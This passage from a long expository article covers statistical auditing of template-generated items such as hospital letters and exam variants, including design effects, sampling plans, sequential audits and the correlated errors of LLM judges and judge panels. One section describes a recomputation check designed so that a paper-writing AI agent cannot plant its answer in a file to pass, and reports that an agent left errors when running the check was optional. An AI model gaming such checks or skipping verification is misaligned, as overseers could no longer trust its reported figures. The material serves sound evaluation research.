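Miller found that the size of the correction varied greatly between real tests. For DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. For RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. It was 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The translations of a problem are variants of a common source, and the ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28 among them.

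Allowing for groups of problems made from the same template does not change any model's score, but it can change whether one model's lead over another is statistically significant. When Gull and colleagues compared 11 models on their engineering problems, a test that treated all 2,250 problems as independent found a significant difference in 45 of the 55 pairs of models. Their main test, which treated each of the 150 templates as one observation, found a significant difference in 36 pairs, or 29 when partly correct answers scored zero.

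Researchers in 2026 differ in whether and how they account for shared errors. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, offers free software that resamples whole groups of questions, but writes that most researchers still report a single accuracy figure and treat the higher one as better. Some researchers first average the results within each family. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, does this with 225 short scenarios, because treating its 6,750 runs as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. Others use the design effect for planning and the bootstrap for the final result. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in notes that an AI agent writes for itself, ρ was 0.077 with ten runs per fact, which raised the number of runs needed in each group from 97 to 164.

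None of these methods works well with only a few families. The pilot's 95% interval would be 10% plus or minus 12 points, which includes impossible error rates below zero. Such intervals are based on the central limit theorem (CLT), and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against relying on it for fewer than a few hundred data points. When errors are strongly shared, the number of templates is a better guide than the number of variants to whether a sample is large enough.

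Grouping can also make a comparison more precise. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four language models each answered the same 120 prompts five times. Because ρ was 0.258, the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent answers for estimates across prompts. But when the researchers compared the models, the differences between prompts largely cancelled out because they affected all four alike. A hospital choosing between two language models could have each model reword letters from the same templates, then compare their error rates template by template.

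### A finished batch and the next one

An auditor who wants only the error rate of a finished batch can often ignore ρ. Suppose 200 of the hospital's 10,000 letters are wrong, and the auditor draws 300 at random from the entire batch. Every possible set of 300 letters is equally likely, so it makes no difference whether the 200 bad ones all come from the eye clinic or are scattered across all 50 clinics. It would make a great difference if the auditor picked 15 clinics at random and read 20 letters from each:

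| Where the 200 bad letters are | Chance that 300 random letters include none | Chance that 20 letters from each of 15 clinics include none |
|---|---|---|
| All at the eye clinic | 0.2% | 70% |
| Four at each of the 50 clinics | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The 70% is the chance of not picking the eye clinic. If the auditor did pick it, 20 of the 300 letters would be wrong, and the estimate would be 6.7% instead of the true 2%. The design effect measures how much drawing the sample clinic by clinic, rather than letter by letter, increases the variance of the estimate.

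The correlation matters again when the claim goes beyond the batch, however the auditor drew the sample. Suppose a publisher has made 100 variants from each of 100 templates, and all the variants of five templates are wrong. Someone who reads all 10,000 variants knows that exactly 5% of the batch is wrong. But to estimate the failure rate of future templates from the same writers, they have only 100 observations, five of them failures, so the 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%.

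Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, apply much the same distinction as Deming's to tests of AI models. NIST's *New Report* defines *benchmark accuracy* as a model's performance on the questions in the test, and *generalized accuracy* as its performance on the wider range of similar questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a fixed test even when the evidence is too weak to show a difference on similar questions.

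New variants of old templates fall between a finished batch and a set of new templates. If the same program keeps drawing values from the same range, the old error rate is a fair forecast of the average rate in new batches. But the number of errors in any one batch may vary widely if new values can introduce errors that many variants share. If the hospital's 10,000 letters from 50 clinics contain 100 bad letters on average, even a ρ of 0.1 within clinics raises the standard deviation from about 10 to about 45.

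## Choosing which variants to check and how many

An auditor who has time to read 300 items needs a different plan for one large family of variants than for many small ones. The hospital has one template and 10,000 letters, and its main risk is a rare slot value that makes a few of the letters wrong. A publisher of exam questions may have 1,000 templates with 30 variants each, where the main risk is a bad template whose variants nobody reads.

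### One template, thousands of variants

If a flaw affects a share *p* of the letters, a random sample of *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) letters, rounded up, has a 95% chance of including at least one bad one. This sample size comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, the formula behind VeRA's error bounds. Quality Digest gives the same formula for any confidence level and calls it the success run theorem.

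| Share of letters with the flaw | Random letters needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For small shares, dividing 3 by the share gives nearly the same answer. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* states the third row in reverse: 299 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that at least 99% of the items are sound. In a mailing of 10,000, that still allows up to 100 bad letters.

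If a flaw affects only 20 of the 10,000 letters, a random sample of 300 will contain none of them about 54% of the time. Each bad letter has a 97% chance of being left out of the sample, and 0.97²⁰ is about 0.54. The auditor would have to read about 1,390 random letters for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one.

### Sampling by slot value

Suppose those 20 letters tell patients, "Do not eat for 360 hours", because a clerk entered six hours in minutes. The [hours] column of the finished batch may contain only nine different values. A program can list them, and the auditor can read one letter for each. One of those nine letters will contain the error, which a random sample of 300 would probably have missed.

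This is an extreme form of *stratified sampling*, in which the auditor divides the items into groups, called strata, and samples from each. Stratifying helps only if the strata match the cause of the error. Suppose the auditor had taken six letters from each of the 50 clinics, 300 in all, and the 20 bad letters all came from one clinic with 200 patients. The sample would still have had a 53% chance of missing all of them, hardly better than with no strata. A sample with one letter per value can also miss an error that depends on two slots at once or on the length of the letter. It is therefore sensible to choose some of the letters at random.

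A stratified sample can also give a misleading error rate. One of the nine sampled letters is wrong, a rate of 11%, but the true rate in the mailing is 0.2%. To estimate the true rate, the auditor has to weight each sampled letter by the number of letters it represents, which here means counting the bad one as 20 out of 10,000.

### Many templates, a few variants each

The exam publisher's auditor could use 300 checks to read five variants from each of 60 templates or 20 variants from each of 15. If ρ, the correlation between variants of one template, is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 for the first plan and 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5 for the second. The first plan is then equivalent to 100 independent checks, and the second to about 29.

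| Plan for 300 checks | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.5 | Worth at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 templates × 1 variant | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 60 templates × 5 variants | 214 | 100 | 65 |
| 15 templates × 20 variants | 103 | 29 | 17 |

Spreading the checks across more templates also makes it easier to find a bad one. If 50 of the 1,000 templates are wrong in every variant, a random sample of 60 templates will miss all 50 about 4% of the time, and a sample of 15 will miss them 46% of the time. When an error appears only in some variants, reading 20 variants of a template is more likely to catch it than reading five. But even if each bad template fails in only six of its 30 variants, checking five variants from each of 60 templates will miss every error about 11% of the time, compared with 46% for 20 variants from each of 15 templates.

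Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school arithmetic problems made from templates. For a small language model's results, ρ was 0.74. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and recorded how much the model's score varied between draws. The standard deviation was 2.65 percentage points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.24 with ten problems from each of ten templates. An auditor's error rate is also an average of right-or-wrong results, so it would vary more when the same number of variants comes from fewer templates.

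An ordinary 95% confidence interval, which ignores the templates, contained the true score in only 51% of the draws from ten templates. Resampling whole templates from the same draw raised this to 85%, which is still too low, because ten templates are too few to estimate well how much templates differ. Qiu reached at least 93% by estimating ρ from a separate pilot and widening the ordinary interval accordingly. An auditor who can open only a few templates should therefore take ρ from an earlier audit, if there is one.

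The simple design effect was less accurate for planning. It predicted that the standard deviation would be 2.77 times as large with ten templates as with 100, but the measured ratio was 3.52. The 100-template sample included a large share of the available templates, so it was more precise than the formula predicts. When Qiu allowed for this, the predicted ratio rose to 3.49.

Concentrating the checks loses much less information when ρ is small. In SWE-bench Verified, a test made of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, a typical ρ within a repository was 0.037. Forty tasks from only two repositories gave about as much information as 26 random ones. But the average was off by 3 to 4 points, because Qiu had picked repositories with equal probability regardless of size, which gave tasks in large ones too little weight. The same would happen to an auditor who picked templates with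 equal probability when some had ten variants and others 1,000.

Checking the same item again usually adds even less than checking another variant. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways of using a fixed number of calls to a language model. Repeating every call three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the calls on new items first, then on new prompts once the items ran out.

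### Balancing the cost of templates and variants

The first variant checked from a template takes longer than later ones, because the reader has to understand the problem, look up the facts behind it and work out how to recognise a correct answer. Other variants of the same template are then quick to check. If every check took the same time, the best plan would be to read one variant from each of 300 templates.

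Let *c*₁ be the cost of opening a template, *c*₂ the cost of checking one variant, *k* the number of templates and *m* the number of variants read from each. The total cost is *C* = *k*(*c*₁ + *mc*₂). If *V* is the variance of a single check, the variance of the estimated error rate is:

*V*(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) / (*km*) = (*V* / *k*) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / *m*)

Replacing *k* with *C* / (*c*₁ + *mc*₂) and multiplying out gives:

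(*V* / *C*) × (*c*₁ρ + *c*₂(1 − ρ) + *mc*₂ρ + *c*₁(1 − ρ) / *m*)

Only the last two terms depend on *m*. One grows as *m* increases and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at:

*m* = √((*c*₁ / *c*₂) × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

If it takes 30 minutes to open a template and five to check a variant, the cost ratio is 6. With ρ = 0.5, *m* is √6, or about 2.4, so the auditor should read two or three variants of each template. With ρ = 0.1 the answer is about seven, and with ρ = 0.9 it is one. Here is what an auditor could do in 40 hours if ρ is 0.5:

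| Variants read per template | Templates opened | Variants read in all | Equivalent independent variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| 2 | 60 | 120 | 80 |
| 3 | 53 | 159 | 80 |
| 5 | 43 | 215 | 72 |
| 20 | 18 | 360 | 34 |

The auditor who reads 360 variants learns less than half as much about the overall error rate as the one who reads 120. Small departures from the best number make little difference, so a rough guess at ρ is good enough. Reading at least two variants also lets the auditor estimate ρ for the next audit.

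The rule comes from survey research. *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys* (Aliaga and Ren, 2006) applied it to household interviews in developing countries, where "opening" an area means travelling there and listing its households. Their cost ratios averaged about 20, and ρ averaged 0.06 in a study of 48 surveys, so they recommended interviewing about 20 women in each area. Variants of a template are much more alike than neighbours are, so 20 would be a poor guide for the exam publisher.

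Snijders (2001), in *Sampling*, points out that the best number of variants to read per template, *m*, does not depend on the budget. An auditor with twice as much time should open twice as many templates and still read *m* variants from each. This rule is for estimating an average error rate, but a publisher that wants to approve each template separately has to open all 1,000.

### An audit of 600 environments out of 97,659

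*POSEIDON* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn 7,110 public repositories of scientific code into 97,659 training environments for AI systems. Each environment contains a task, its data, a reference solution and a grading script. Each repository supplied 14 environments on average, so the dataset has many sources with a few variants each.

After an automatic check, the researchers drew 600 environments for people to review. They stratified the sample by scientific discipline, task type and difficulty, in proportion to the whole collection, but took at least ten from every combination of discipline and task type. Otherwise, a small discipline might have contributed only one or two.

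Three reviewers with PhDs or equivalent research experience, at least one an expert in the discipline, judged each environment separately without seeing the automatic checker's verdict. A separate procedure ran the reference program twice and gave the grading script at least two wrong answers to see whether it would reject them. Of the 600 environments, 573 (95.5%) passed every criterion. The other 27 either failed a criterion or could not be verified, and Zhang and colleagues counted both kinds as failures.

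If the same rate holds for the whole collection, about 4,400 of its environments are faulty or unverifiable. But the 95.5% is unweighted, and small disciplines may be heavily overrepresented in the sample. With ten disciplines and four types of task, the minimum of ten per combination could fill up to 400 of the 600 places. A weighted average would correct for this. The sample is also too small to give a precise error rate for any one combination, because ten environments without a failure are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%.

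The researchers did not stratify by repository. This hardly matters for the overall rate, because few of 600 environments drawn from such a large collection will share a repository, so the design effect should be small. But the sample can't be used to identify which repositories are bad, since more than 90% of them had no environment in it. A good place to start looking is the other environments from the repositories behind the 27 failures, because a mistake in a repository's code or data could affect every environment made from it. At the average of 14 environments per repository, that would mean opening about 350 more.

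### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Often an office only needs to know whether to send the batch, not what its error rate is. In *acceptance sampling*, the office fixes *n* and *d* in advance, reads *n* items, and rejects the batch if *d* or more are wrong. The samples can be small, and nobody can move the threshold after seeing the results.

In *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* (2013), Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues designed such a rule for household records kept by community health workers in Rwanda. They wanted to reject areas where at least 25% of the records were wrong and accept those where 5% or fewer were. If errors are independent, reading 20 records from each area and rejecting the area if three or more are wrong does this well. An area with 25% errors passes 9% of the time, and one with 5% errors fails 8% of the time. The rule is much less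 useful between the two thresholds, where an area with 13% errors, for example, has about an even chance of passing.

Reading many records from a few workers saves travel but weakens the test. At ρ = 0.1, 20 records from 20 different workers are enough, but an auditor who visits only two workers needs 68 records from each. At ρ = 0.2, no number of records from two or three workers is enough. In general, the auditor needs at least ρ × *n* workers, where *n* is the number of records that would be enough if errors were independent, because each family is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent items. An exam publisher using the same thresholds with ρ = 0.5 would have to check variants from at least ten templates, however many it read from each.

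Guessing ρ too low makes bad areas more likely to pass. Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues simulated a plan with five records from each of four workers, designed for ρ = 0.01. When ρ was really 0.2, bad areas passed 17% of the time instead of 10%. *Quality Control and Structural Reliability* (2025) similarly warns that ignoring the correlation between successive concrete samples can make acceptance probabilities too optimistic.

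Errors shared across all the families are even more dangerous. Olives, Pagano and colleagues (2009), in *Cluster designs to assess the prevalence of acute malnutrition*, simulated surveys of 67 clusters with three children in each. An area where 10% of children were malnourished wrongly passed 5.4% of the time if cases were independent, and 9.7% if the correlation within clusters (ρ) was 0.25. Adding a correlation of only 0.05 between children in different clusters raised the figure to about 40%.

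An exam publisher might use a language model that writes all the variants and does worse on some days than on others. A random sample from a finished batch can still support a decision about that batch, but not about the model. *Precision follows the decision* (2026) makes this point about tablets, which resemble others from the same production lot because they come from the same blend. A forecast for the next lot depends on how strong that resemblance is, and testing a single lot cannot show this.

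Acceptance sampling can also let a systematic mistake through when a machine makes the items. If the rule is to reject a batch at three errors, a batch with two errors passes. Both errors might be letters that say "Do not eat for 360 hours". The auditor would then have found a systematic mistake, but the rule would still allow the mailing to go out. The auditor should therefore trace every error to its cause before counting it.

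### Stopping early

In a *sequential* audit, the auditor decides after each item or group of items whether to accept the batch, reject it or keep reading, so the number of checks isn't fixed in advance. This saves a lot of work when the evidence is clear. In the malnutrition simulations, the sequential version needed about 23 clusters on average in a bad area and 33 in a good one, instead of 67. But it was less reliable. A bad area passed 9.5% of the time when children's results were independent and 15.8% of the time when the correlation within clusters (ρ) was 0.25.

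Shared errors are a problem for the stopping rules, which Olives and colleagues calculated as if the children were independent. Three malnourished children in the first cluster were therefore enough to end the survey and classify the area as bad. If the exam publisher used these rules, with each template as a cluster of three variants, it would reject the whole batch if the first template it opened was bad.

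The opposite mistake, accepting a bad batch, is more dangerous. The same rules accept a batch after 15 clusters without a case. If 10% of the variants are bad, the chance of drawing 45 clean ones in a row is 0.9⁴⁵, or less than 1%, when errors are independent, but 0.9¹⁵, or 21%, when every template is either entirely right or entirely wrong. An auditor can avoid both mistakes by treating each template as one observation, although this gives up some of the savings.

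Savings are also small when the true rate is close to the threshold. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) tested automated decisions for discrimination. A sequential audit using one measure reached the right verdict every time with fewer than 250 samples on average, compared with 4,000 for a fixed audit. When it used another measure on the same data, it needed about 2,500 samples or more and was right only 20% to 30% of the time, counting undecided audits as wrong.

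An auditor who recalculates an ordinary confidence interval after every letter, and stops as soon as it clears the threshold, has many chances to get a pass by luck. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) allows auditors to use the results so far to decide what to read next and when to stop, provided they fix the rule for doing so before they see any results.

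### Reading the riskiest variants first

A wrong fasting time is more dangerous for a patient with diabetes than for most other patients, so the hospital might read 100 of its 200 letters to diabetes patients and only 200 of the other 9,800. Each diabetes letter in the sample then represents two letters, and each of the others represents 49. If the auditor finds four wrong letters in the first group and one in the second, the estimate is 4 × 2 + 1 × 49 = 57 wrong letters, or 0.57%. The unweighted rate of five in 300 would be 1.7%.

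Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, automated this approach for 33,403 records of wildlife in Kenya. Payments to landowners can depend on how diverse the wildlife is, so labelling a cow as a lion costs more than confusing two common species. In their data, the diversity score fell from 8.16 with the submitted labels to 4.94 after experts checked them.

Their method puts records with the same label and camera station in one stratum. It predicts from earlier reviews how uncertain each stratum still is, and assigns more reviews to strata that are both large and uncertain. To protect against bad predictions, it reserves a fixed share of the reviews for records chosen at random and weights every result by the inverse of the record's chance of selection. A wrong prediction therefore makes the audit slower but does not bias the estimate. The method calculates a *confidence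 sequence*, a series of intervals that remain valid whenever the auditor stops.

Lin and colleagues needed a median of 603 reviews to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points. An earlier method with the same kind of guarantee needed 4,021. The two methods also calculate their intervals differently, so not all of the reduction comes from choosing records well.

The guarantee holds even if the errors are strongly shared, but it covers only the average for the records in the collection, so the auditor could still miss an important flaw. Concentrating on known risks makes unknown ones easier to miss. If the 20 letters with "360 hours" are all outside the diabetes group, the hospital's plan misses all of them 66% of the time, while checking 300 letters at random misses them 54% of the time. CrowdStrike's faulty variant would probably have looked low-risk too, because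 four earlier variants of the same template had worked.

### Grouping copies in a spreadsheet

Spreadsheet auditors have a similar problem, because people usually write a formula once and copy it, with any mistakes, into many cells. *A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context* (Clermont, Hanin and Mittermeir, 2008) describes software that grouped cells with identical formulas into classes and highlighted each class on the sheet. The auditor examined each formula once and then checked that its copies were in the right places.

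One audit covered 78 worksheets that an international company used for its accounts. The sheets had 36,429 formulas in 1,859 classes, or about 20 per class. The audit found 1,832 wrong cells, which came from only 109 separate mistakes. In 1,222 of those cells, someone had typed a fixed number where there should have been a formula. The number may have been right at the time, but it would not update when the figures around it changed.

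Of the wrong cells, 241 already affected results. The other 1,591 were likely to affect them only after a later change, so a check of the displayed numbers would have missed them. But a fixed number in a column of copied formulas is easy to see once the software has highlighted the rest of the column. A computer science student with little knowledge of bookkeeping audited all 60,446 occupied cells in ten weeks. The student confirmed each error with the person who had made the sheet, but nobody measured how many errors the audit missed.

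The hospital can group its letters in much the same way. A program replaces each filled-in value with the name of its slot and puts letters with identical text together. The 10,000 letters form two classes, 9,800 with "Do not eat for [hours] hours" and the eye clinic's 200 with "Do not eat for hours". Reading one letter from each class is enough to find the missing value.

The 20 letters with "360 hours" would be in the large class because only their values are unusual, so the auditor still needs the list of values. If a language model has reworded every letter, almost every letter will be in its own class, and grouping by identical text will save no work.

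## Using automated checkers without repeating their mistakes

If a language model has reworded every letter, the hospital could have another model compare all 10,000 with the patients' records. The result would then not depend on which letters a sample included. But the checker's instructions are in effect another template, applied 10,000 times. If the checker only has to confirm that each letter's fasting time matches the record, it will pass all 20 letters with the instruction "Do not eat for 360 hours", because 360 is also the number in the record. A checker can also miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the letters. In EngTrace, experts rejected about one in ten of the templates that three LLM judges had passed.

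### How often models share mistakes

Buying a checker from a different company may not avoid shared blind spots, because language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public test, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, each with one right option and three wrong ones. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another test, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

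Random choice is a low standard for comparison, because question writers pick wrong options that look tempting. Comparing the models with each other is more useful. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies.

Kim and colleagues then used single models as judges, with each judge's own answers as the answer key. A judge marked a wrong answer right whenever it had made the same mistake, so weaker models scored too high. It also marked correct answers wrong on questions it had failed itself, so stronger models scored too low.

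Two accurate models will agree often even if their errors are independent. If each is right 90% of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures similarity as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If these two models agreed on 91% of questions with two answer options, their similarity would be 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability a model assigns to each option.

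In one study, nine models judged the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, partly because those models were also more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 between similarity and marks remained. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model, which had scored only 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which had scored 51%. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy. These correlations do not prove that similarity caused the generous marks.

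Similarity is only half of the problem, as a formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, makes clear. If two checkers wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the bad letters, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, the share that gets past both is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two checkers miss 10% and 5% of the bad letters, both would miss 0.5% if their errors were independent, 2.5% if their errors had a correlation of ρ = 0.3, and at most 5%. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open models, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the judgements, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate checker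 may therefore help more than one from a different family.

### What a panel of judges is worth

Another common precaution is to let several judges vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items from each of three sets of language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. On the first set, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the design effect formula, the nine judges were therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent ones. On the other two sets, they were equivalent to at most 2.5.

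The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the first set, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items; if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

People disagreed about many of these items, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been reasonable minority readings. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes. When judges chose the better of two responses, a different task with fixed correct answers, they were worth 2.0. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

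Later studies also find few effective votes, but they suggest that a panel can still be useful. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on the same three kinds of question and found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. Measured by how well it reproduced the spread of human opinion, the panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 human labels per item. They could also improve small panels by replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with less accurate ones whose errors differed more. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt was worth about 2.6 votes, yet it outperformed each of its individual judges.

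Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, included newer models. Each judge chose the better of two responses in the same 400 pairs:

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of a judge | ρ | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
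| Small open models and six stronger ones | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest judges came from different companies and made few errors, but tended to make them on the same pairs. The panel of 11 had more than twice as many effective votes but was less accurate, because its weak members' votes counted equally. An auditor can use the number of effective votes to decide how much weight to give the judges' agreement, but not to choose a panel. On 300 harder pairs about safety, the three strong judges averaged 71% accuracy, while their majority vote was only 68% accurate.

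Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), juries made up of a single Qwen3 model had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one test. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a better use for the extra computation when checking mathematical proofs, which was to have a model search each part of a proof for possible errors and then judge each suspected error separately. With at most 5% of valid proofs wrongly rejected, this caught 70% of the invalid proofs on one set of competition problems, compared with 38% for repeated voting by the same model. An office could likewise ask a judge whether a particular sentence changes the fasting instruction, instead of asking whether the whole letter is correct.

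### Recomputing instead of judging

A program can check a number by recalculating it, without relying on a model's judgment of whether it looks right. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) does this for AI agents that write research papers. For each number in the text, the agent also writes a "recipe", a few lines of code that calculate the number from the raw data. A program reruns the recipe and compares the result with the printed number. The recipe may not contain the printed number, and the data files must be unchanged since the session began, so the agent cannot write its answer into a file and read it back.

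To test the check, Nguyen and Bagci drew 300 of the 1,192 numbers that agents had added or changed in 40 drafts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both audited all 300 from the raw data, without seeing the recipes, because recipes can mislead an auditor. When the researchers repeated an earlier audit without the recipes, the new results contradicted 17 of the 40 errors reported by the first. In about ten of those cases, the first auditor had followed a recipe that calculated a slightly different quantity from the one in the text.

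The two blind audits agreed on 13 errors. A team member then recalculated 122 of the numbers by hand, without seeing the models' verdicts, and found 16 errors. Ten of these were among the 13, the models had disagreed on four, and both models had called the other two correct. A second person repeated 50 of the calculations and reached the same verdict on 47.

| Checker | Errors found, of the 13 both models reported | Errors found, of the 16 a person found | False alarms among the 122 |
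|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a matching stored value | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Rerunning the recipe | 12 | 14 | 27 |
| Sonnet, asked only to flag errors | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Opus, flagging numbers it rated at least 50% likely to be wrong | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| Opus, with a lower threshold | 11 | 12 | 10 |
| Recipe or Opus with the lower threshold | 13 | 16 | 31 |

Recomputing did far better than searching for a matching value, because a large repository contains so many values that a wrong number often resembles one of them. Its advantage over a strong judge is less certain, since finding 14 errors instead of 12 could easily be luck, and recomputing raised more false alarms. But recomputing and the judge missed different errors, and recomputing caught both errors that the two blind audits had passed.

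The recipes missed two errors because the agent had misunderstood what it was counting. For example, one sentence was about 12 distinct data series, but the recipe counted 14 entries because it included two variants of existing series, so the text and the check had the same error. The hospital would have the same problem if it "recomputed" the fasting time from the record that says 360 hours. It would have to use a source that the clerk's mistake had not affected, such as the clinic's own list of procedures.

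The figure of 14 out of 16 may also be too favourable, because the person recalculated only 76 of the 169 numbers that both models and the recipe check had passed. All 76 were correct, but as many as four errors could plausibly remain among the other 93. The writers and auditors were all Claude models, so the test does not show how well the audits would work on text written by another company's model.

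In a separate experiment, Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 errors in 24 papers and had Sonnet revise the papers. When Sonnet could choose whether to run the recipe check, about three errors per paper remained, almost the same as with no check. When the check ran automatically after every edit, none remained. Every planted error was in a number with a correct recipe, which is the easiest case for this method.

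They also found that a judge's score can hide an error the judge has noticed. When a paper contained five wrong numbers, more than 90% of the models' reviews quoted at least one of them, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. An office that uses an LLM judge should therefore keep the judge's specific objections as well as its overall score.

### Changing an item to test the checker

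A *metamorphic test* changes an item in a way that must leave the correct verdict unchanged, then checks whether the checker's verdict changes. For example, the hospital could replace "10:30" with "half past ten" in a letter that its checker had passed. If the checker rejects the new version, one of its two verdicts is wrong, and the hospital can find this error without knowing the correct verdict in advance.

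Xin describes an earlier audit of this kind, which rewrote 4,990 correct mathematical answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four graders. The rewriting didn't change the answers' values, so every rejection was a mistake. The graders' success rates differed by up to 41.3 percentage points on identical answers, and most of the mistakes involved a few features such as spaces, punctuation and formatting codes. A programmer can fix faults like these in the grader before it scores any real answers.

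The simplest test for a judge that compares two answers is to swap their order. Among the eight judges in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, those that reversed their verdicts more often after a swap were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.96. That result comes from a single dataset, but the test requires only one extra call per item.

Some changes to a statement must reverse the checker's verdict. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both statements, they share an error, and an auditor can count such cases without human labels.

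These tests cannot find a checker that is consistently wrong. If the correct word is "smaller", a model that accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller" is wrong both times but does not contradict itself. In the models' written answers, the paired statements exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted. A checker that accepts a 360-hour fast will probably accept it whatever the patient's name is, so the hospital would not find the error by changing the name.

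### LLM judges of text written from data

Checking a letter against a record is a data-to-text task, and researchers have compared LLM judges with people on such tasks. Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, had models list every fact that a text omitted or got wrong and every statement that the data did not support. On machine-written descriptions of database facts, GPT-5.1 found 86.5% of the errors that people recognised, and 63.8% of the errors it reported were real. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task, found fewer errors (74.1%), but slightly more of those it reported were real (69.4%). The people started from errors that the researchers' tool had reported, so they may have been more likely to overlook errors that it missed.

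On texts with planted errors, GPT-5.1 scored 82 out of 100 for detecting omissions and 78 for incorrect facts, but only 18 for unsupported additions. The scoring was strict, because the model had to state each added fact in the expected form, but this is still a serious weakness in a checker of reworded letters.

Planted errors can also mislead us about which checker is best. Two trained models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, scored almost the same on them, 90.9 and 91.7. But when Efimov-Zhang and colleagues compared human ratings of texts with the models' accuracy scores, the correlation was 0.89 for the smaller model and only 0.60 for the larger one.

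Judges can also differ in how readily they report an error. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) tested three models on short hotel advertisements written from longer descriptions. GPT-4o marked far too many errors and o3-mini far too few, though both models are now old. The simplest alternative was to measure the share of an advertisement's words that also appeared in the description. This correlated with people's verdicts at 0.63, close to the 0.67 of the best method tested.

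The human labels had problems too, which matters because agreement with people is useful evidence about a judge only if the people are reliable. Only 24% of the paid online workers who marked errors passed the attention checks, and specialists who examined a sample of the marked errors found that slightly more than half were not errors.

### Correcting a judge's count with human labels

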